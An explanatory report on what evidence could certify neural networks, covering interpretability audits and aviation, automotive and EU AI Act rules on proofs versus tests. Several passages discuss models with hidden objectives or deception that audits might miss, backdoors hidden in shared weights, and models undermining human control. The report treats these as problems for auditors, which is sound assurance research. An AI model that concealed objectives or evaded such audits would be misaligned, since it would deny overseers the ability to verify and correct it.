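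*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that tracing a behaviour takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on what counts as a single job.

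*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, explains part of the earlier confusion. One neuron in a Llama model pushes the model towards the word "John" in text about the Gospels and in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The mixture looks arbitrary when only the input texts are compared. Judged by what they add to the output, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

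*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from Goodfire, tested whether short descriptions of neurons are useful for prediction. AI agents wrote the descriptions for a larger Qwen model. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternatives were random text. Replacing a neuron with a simulation based on its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. Switching off the weakest 92% of activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

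If these results hold up, an auditor can study the model's own parts instead of trusting a second network's approximation of them. That would be progress, but the results are still averages over samples of text, so a behaviour that appears on one token in a million could disappear without visibly changing the average error.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a similar point. Interpretability is supposed to warn about new behaviour in unusual situations, so everything depends on which texts the researchers used. The post asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, strange token sequences and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

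Scale is another difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needs. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3% of those 286,000 could not be explained, about 8,600 unexplained neurons would contribute to every token. Most of them would probably be harmless, but a certifier would need a reason to think so. Proofs based on a network's mechanism have had the same problem with the parts they leave unexplained.

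### What would support a certificate

Auditors could accept that the evidence is statistical and measure how reliable their method is. They would fix the method in advance and apply it to many models, each with a different hidden objective. To claim with 95% confidence that the method misses at most 5% of such objectives, they would need to find the objective in all of about 60 models. They would also need models without hidden objectives, to measure false alarms. Automated auditing makes an experiment of this size practical. Choosing the 60 models is harder, since objectives that researchers plant may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training.

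The researchers who find neurons readable could instead try to deduce a model's behavior from its internals. They would have to show that their descriptions account for everything that could change a particular answer over a stated set of inputs, and put a limit on the effect of whatever the descriptions leave out. A description that is right 95% of the time doesn't meet these requirements.

Sceptics have an easier task, because they can show that a method is fallible by producing one model whose deception it misses. The cryptographic results on concealed structure suggest that a determined developer could build such a model. To show that the method also fails on models from ordinary training, sceptics would have to run the same kind of experiment as everyone else.

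Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Until a developer states which behaviour it rules out, in which situations and at what rate, even an auditor with full access to the weights can report findings but has no definite claim to certify.

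## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

Aviation has the most detailed rules on what counts as evidence that software is safe, and its regulators have spent several years working out how to apply them to neural networks. The rules for ordinary software already allow a proof to replace some tests, so they are the clearest precedent for the weak form of the claim.

### How aviation certifies ordinary software

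American and European regulators both accept DO-178C, a standard from 2011, as the normal way to show that airborne software is safe enough. The amount of work depends on the worst effect that a failure could have, which engineers express as a letter, the design assurance level (DAL):

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | every statement and decision, and the separate effect of each condition |
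| B | hazardous | 69 | every statement and decision |
| C | major | 62 | every statement |
| D | minor | 26 | no set share of the code |

At the higher levels, developers work through these steps:

1. Write requirements for what the software must do.
2. Break them down into requirements detailed enough to write code from.
3. Write the code, and record which requirement each part serves. Engineers call this traceability.
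4. Write tests from the requirements, without looking at the code, and run them.
5. Measure how much of the code the tests exercised, which engineers call structural coverage, and account for the rest.

Step 5 is meant to find code that no requirement calls for. If every test passes but some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

Suppose an alarm must sound if the landing gear is up and either the altitude or the speed is low. A single test that sets off the alarm can run every statement, but checking both outcomes of the decision takes two tests. At level A, the tests must also show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four of the eight possible combinations.

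None of this evidence measures a failure rate. Levy and Perl explain that a separate standard for whole systems, ARP4754, limits critical functions such as flight control to a failure probability of 10^-9 per hour. But DO-178C relies on disciplined development and doesn't require anyone to show by testing that software meets that limit. Butler and Finelli found such testing infeasible.

Levy and Perl add that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software developed under the standard. That record is impressive, but it depends on what counts as a software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements were dangerous, so proving that the code met them would not have prevented either crash.

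### Why coverage says little about a network

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that one test of a network can reach 100% structural coverage, the same weakness that Pei and colleagues found in ordinary code coverage. More seriously, coverage can no longer reveal unintended behaviour. In ordinary software, an unwanted function often sits in code that the tests never reach, but a backdoor in a network can share all its weights with normal behaviour, so there may be no unused part to notice.

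Traceability also fails for neural networks. In the small example network, no reviewer could say which part of the requirement "y is at most 3" the weight of −1 serves. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of the aviation supplier Collins Aerospace calls the traceability objectives irrelevant to networks for this reason, and says the open question is how to show that training has not introduced unintended behaviour.

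### Which tests a proof may replace

DO-333, the 2011 supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, allows developers to use proofs instead of tests to show that a program meets its requirements and handles abnormal inputs. Developers who do this must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify every assumption, and show that the method is sound.

If proofs replace tests, there are no test runs from which to measure structural coverage. Developers instead have to show that:

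- the proofs cover each requirement completely
- the requirements are complete, so that they specify an output for every input
- no output depends on an input that it shouldn't depend on
- the program contains no code without a purpose.

Developers must still run some tests. One DO-178C objective is that the finished program works on the computer that will run it, and DO-333 accepts only tests on that hardware as evidence of this. A proof about the code can't show that the processor responds to its sensors in time, or that the program never runs out of memory. If the proof is about the source code, the developer must also show that translating that code into machine instructions preserved the proved property.

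Even before the supplement existed, Airbus had used proofs instead of unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, for some of the software on the A380 airliner.

This precedent supports the weak form of the claim and counts against the strong form. For networks, the hardest item on the list is likely to be the complete set of requirements, since developers often choose a network because nobody can write those requirements in full. The check on dependence also reveals little about an image classifier, because every output normally depends on every pixel.

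The exception is a network, often called a surrogate, that replaces an existing program. For example, the table that the ACAS Xu networks replaced could serve as their specification. Cofer singles out such applications, which use a network only to save memory or computing time, as ones where engineers may be able to show that the network has no unintended behaviour. However, surrogates are also the easiest networks to test, because the old program can check any number of outputs automatically.

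Regulators also need a reason to trust the verifier. If a tool replaces a required step and nobody checks its output, DO-178C requires developers to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough. That could be difficult for a large verifier, since most of those in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result. If the verifier writes out its proofs, a developer could presumably qualify only the small program that checks them.

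In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applies the same principle to tools that use AI. It proposes that these tools may not need qualification if someone verifies their output fully and independently. An AI system that writes proofs seems to fit this description, as long as a trusted checker accepts every proof.

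### Rules for learned components

The table shows how the main documents treat proofs and tests.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Formal analysis | Can developers omit testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 (ordinary software) | in use | allowed | partly, but not on the target hardware |
| EASA guidance, Issue 02 | in use for early applications | allowed, and expected for one objective | no |
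| ED-324 / ARP6983 (aviation) | draft | expected to be allowed | no sign of it |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (robustness) | published 2023 | the subject of the standard | doesn't settle this |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | published 2024 | allowed | no |
| EU AI Act | in force, with duties phased in | not mentioned | no |

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 is the most detailed of these documents on networks. It covers networks that stop learning before they go into service. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not at first accept learned components at level A or B.

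EASA calls formal methods a promising way to show robustness in adverse conditions, but says they appear limited to local evaluations, meaning proofs around individual inputs. It also suggests using the weights to improve testing, by having solvers search for inputs that cause errors so that developers can add them to the training data.

EASA comes closest to requiring proofs when a developer converts a trained network to run on aircraft hardware, for example by storing the weights with fewer bits. The developer must show that the conversion has not damaged the network's properties, and EASA expects "specific verification methods (e.g. formal methods)" to be necessary. But elsewhere in the same paper, EASA says one way to show this is to run both versions on the same test set and get the same results, so a developer could argue that tests are enough.

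The guidance is much firmer about testing. Developers must measure the trained network's performance on a separate test set before and after conversion. They must also test it against its requirements on the target hardware, and again when it is connected to the rest of its subsystem, including the sensors.

Instead of structural coverage, EASA asks developers to cover the operating conditions, including every pair of operating parameters. Suppose there are ten parameters, such as visibility and altitude, each divided into five ranges. There are then almost ten million combinations, but only 1,125 pairs of ranges. Each test covers 45 of those pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests could cover them all. These tests would catch a network that fails whenever fog and low sun occur together, but might miss one that fails only when the runway is also wet.

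EASA also requires a numerical bound on how much worse the network may do on new inputs than in development. It acknowledges that bounds based on a network's complexity are often too loose for large networks, and suggests calculating the bound from a large separate test set in the meantime, which in practice is black-box evidence. Collins Aerospace has been working on an alternative. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière) describes it as a bound with a mathematical guarantee instead of a statistical confidence level.

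EASA is turning its guidance into regulation. Its first proposal, from November 2025, sets general standards for systems that assist people or work alongside them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. EASA's official description of the rulemaking task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is based on the 2024 guidance, so the final rules will probably keep the emphasis on testing.

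In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of the next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. Developers still have little official help in choosing their evidence. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools or methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

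A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning, to be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, they planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The committee's page on EUROCAE's website, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and supporting documents due in June 2027.

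The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. In Cofer's 2023 outline of the draft, developers first show that the trained network generalises, stays stable and handles unusual inputs. They then check the finished version's performance and robustness on the target hardware. Developers could use proofs in the first stage, but the hardware checks look much like those that DO-333 leaves to testing.

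The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and includes too little about the network they deploy. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the characteristics for which the FAA expects evidence, including the expected error, the confidence in that figure, and how much a slight change in input changes the output. Proofs could supply strong evidence about the last characteristic. The expected error is an average over real conditions, so it will almost certainly have to be estimated from data.

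ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the only document in the table devoted to formal analysis of neural networks. It sets out how to state a robustness property, choose a formal method and report the result. But it is voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires it, and robustness is only part of what a certifier needs to know. A newer draft, ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3, also includes formal methods in its guidance on verifying AI systems.

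ISO/PAS 8800 extends the car industry's safety standards to AI. It calls for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Manufacturers can choose much of that evidence, including formal verification, but tests of the component and the vehicle remain part of the process. This follows the industry's practice for ordinary software. The older standard ISO 26262 recommends formal verification only for the two most critical of its four safety levels, but strongly recommends requirements-based tests for all four.

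### The Collins Aerospace study

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises a joint project in which EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a realistic network. The network uses a series of measurements that indicate a mechanical bearing's condition over time to estimate how much longer the bearing will last in an aircraft. Maintenance crews on the ground use the estimate.

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) describe the two main properties in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. Stability means that small changes in the measurements can change the estimate only slightly. Monotonicity means that the estimate moves in the right direction. For example, worsening signs of wear don't raise it.

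Engineers would like both properties to hold for every possible series of measurements, but proving that was too difficult. The team instead stated a local version of each property for every point in a representative set of test data. Suppose the network estimates 120 hours for one series, and small measurement errors are allowed to change the estimate by at most ten hours. The verifier must then prove that every series within the permitted distance of that one gives an estimate between 110 and 130 hours.

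Kirov and colleagues combined abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulation, which can find a violation. Abstract interpretation is the family of methods that includes interval and linear bounds. A case that neither method settles stays open.

The study showed that existing verifiers can handle a network that a supplier wants to use. EASA concluded that the method could help meet some of its objectives for stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools needed further development to handle larger networks.

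Much of the evidence still has to come from data. The proofs cover the neighbourhoods of the test points and leave gaps between them. Kirov and colleagues left to future work how well such local proofs can substitute for a proof of the global property. They also used statistical methods to check the quality of the data. Neither property shows that the estimates are accurate, which only records of real bearings can do.

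Collins also analysed a Boeing collision-avoidance network with the verifier Marabou, in work that Cofer summarises. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction and less than 2,750 metres away. It also found that the aircraft failed to turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance. In a separate demonstration, the team used a deliberately defective network to try out a monitor that could replace the network's avoidance plan with one from a backup planner.

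### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider can sell a high-risk system. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and law enforcement, as well as safety components of many regulated products. The provider must show that the system meets requirements for risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

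For most of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself. An outside body assesses some biometric systems, and products that already need outside assessment under other EU laws.

The Act doesn't specify a technical method for showing that a network is accurate or robust, and Levy and Perl object that it doesn't set an acceptable failure probability either. They propose filling both gaps with statistical certificates. Article 9 does require providers to test every high-risk system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand. The technical documentation must include signed test reports. A provider could submit a proof in addition to the tests, but not instead of them.

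Under Annex VII of the Act, outside assessors can have white-box access to the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary and all other reasonable ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. This suits companies that want to protect their weights, but assessments will rarely include analysis of the weights unless the provider offers it.

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would delay these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, mainly because the technical standards meant to fill in the details were late.

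Aircraft makers will deal with EASA's rules instead of the AI Act's own conformity assessment. Under Article 108 of the Act, the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes aviation rules, and EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as its response to those requirements.

### Networks that regulators have accepted so far

The clearest aviation example is a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that took much more computing time. The function is level D, the lowest level with any objectives, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins and the FAA chose this function so they could work out what evidence to require without much risk to flights.

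Collins described the network's design, its intended operating conditions, the source of its training data, the training process, and the test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper, a document that records how an applicant may comply with the rules in an unusual case. The issue paper settles what evidence the FAA will accept for the function in several types of equipment, but it is not an approval of the equipment.

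The evidence was mostly black-box, plus records of how Collins built the network. That is normal for level D. Cofer describes software at this level as a black box because developers have to show that it meets its requirements, but very little about how it works inside.

In 2023 Cofer proposed a second route, based on a network's simplicity rather than its low criticality. Networks could be certified up to level A if they had only a few numerical inputs with known ranges, which rules out images. Developers would have to show that the network has no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense tests. Proofs would matter far more on this route, but Cofer still treats them as one option.

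Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 overview of its work describes guidance, rulemaking and research, but names no approved system. Research has moved on to harder cases, such as the runway alignment system in the FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), but this is a research report and doesn't commit the FAA to accepting such a system.

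Medical regulators have gone much further. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that uses neural networks to detect diabetic eye disease in images without a doctor interpreting them. The agency put it in class II, for moderate-risk devices. The main evidence was a trial with 900 patients, in which the system was right for 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of the others. Replacing that trial with a proof would almost certainly have required a formal definition of the disease. The agency has since authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI.
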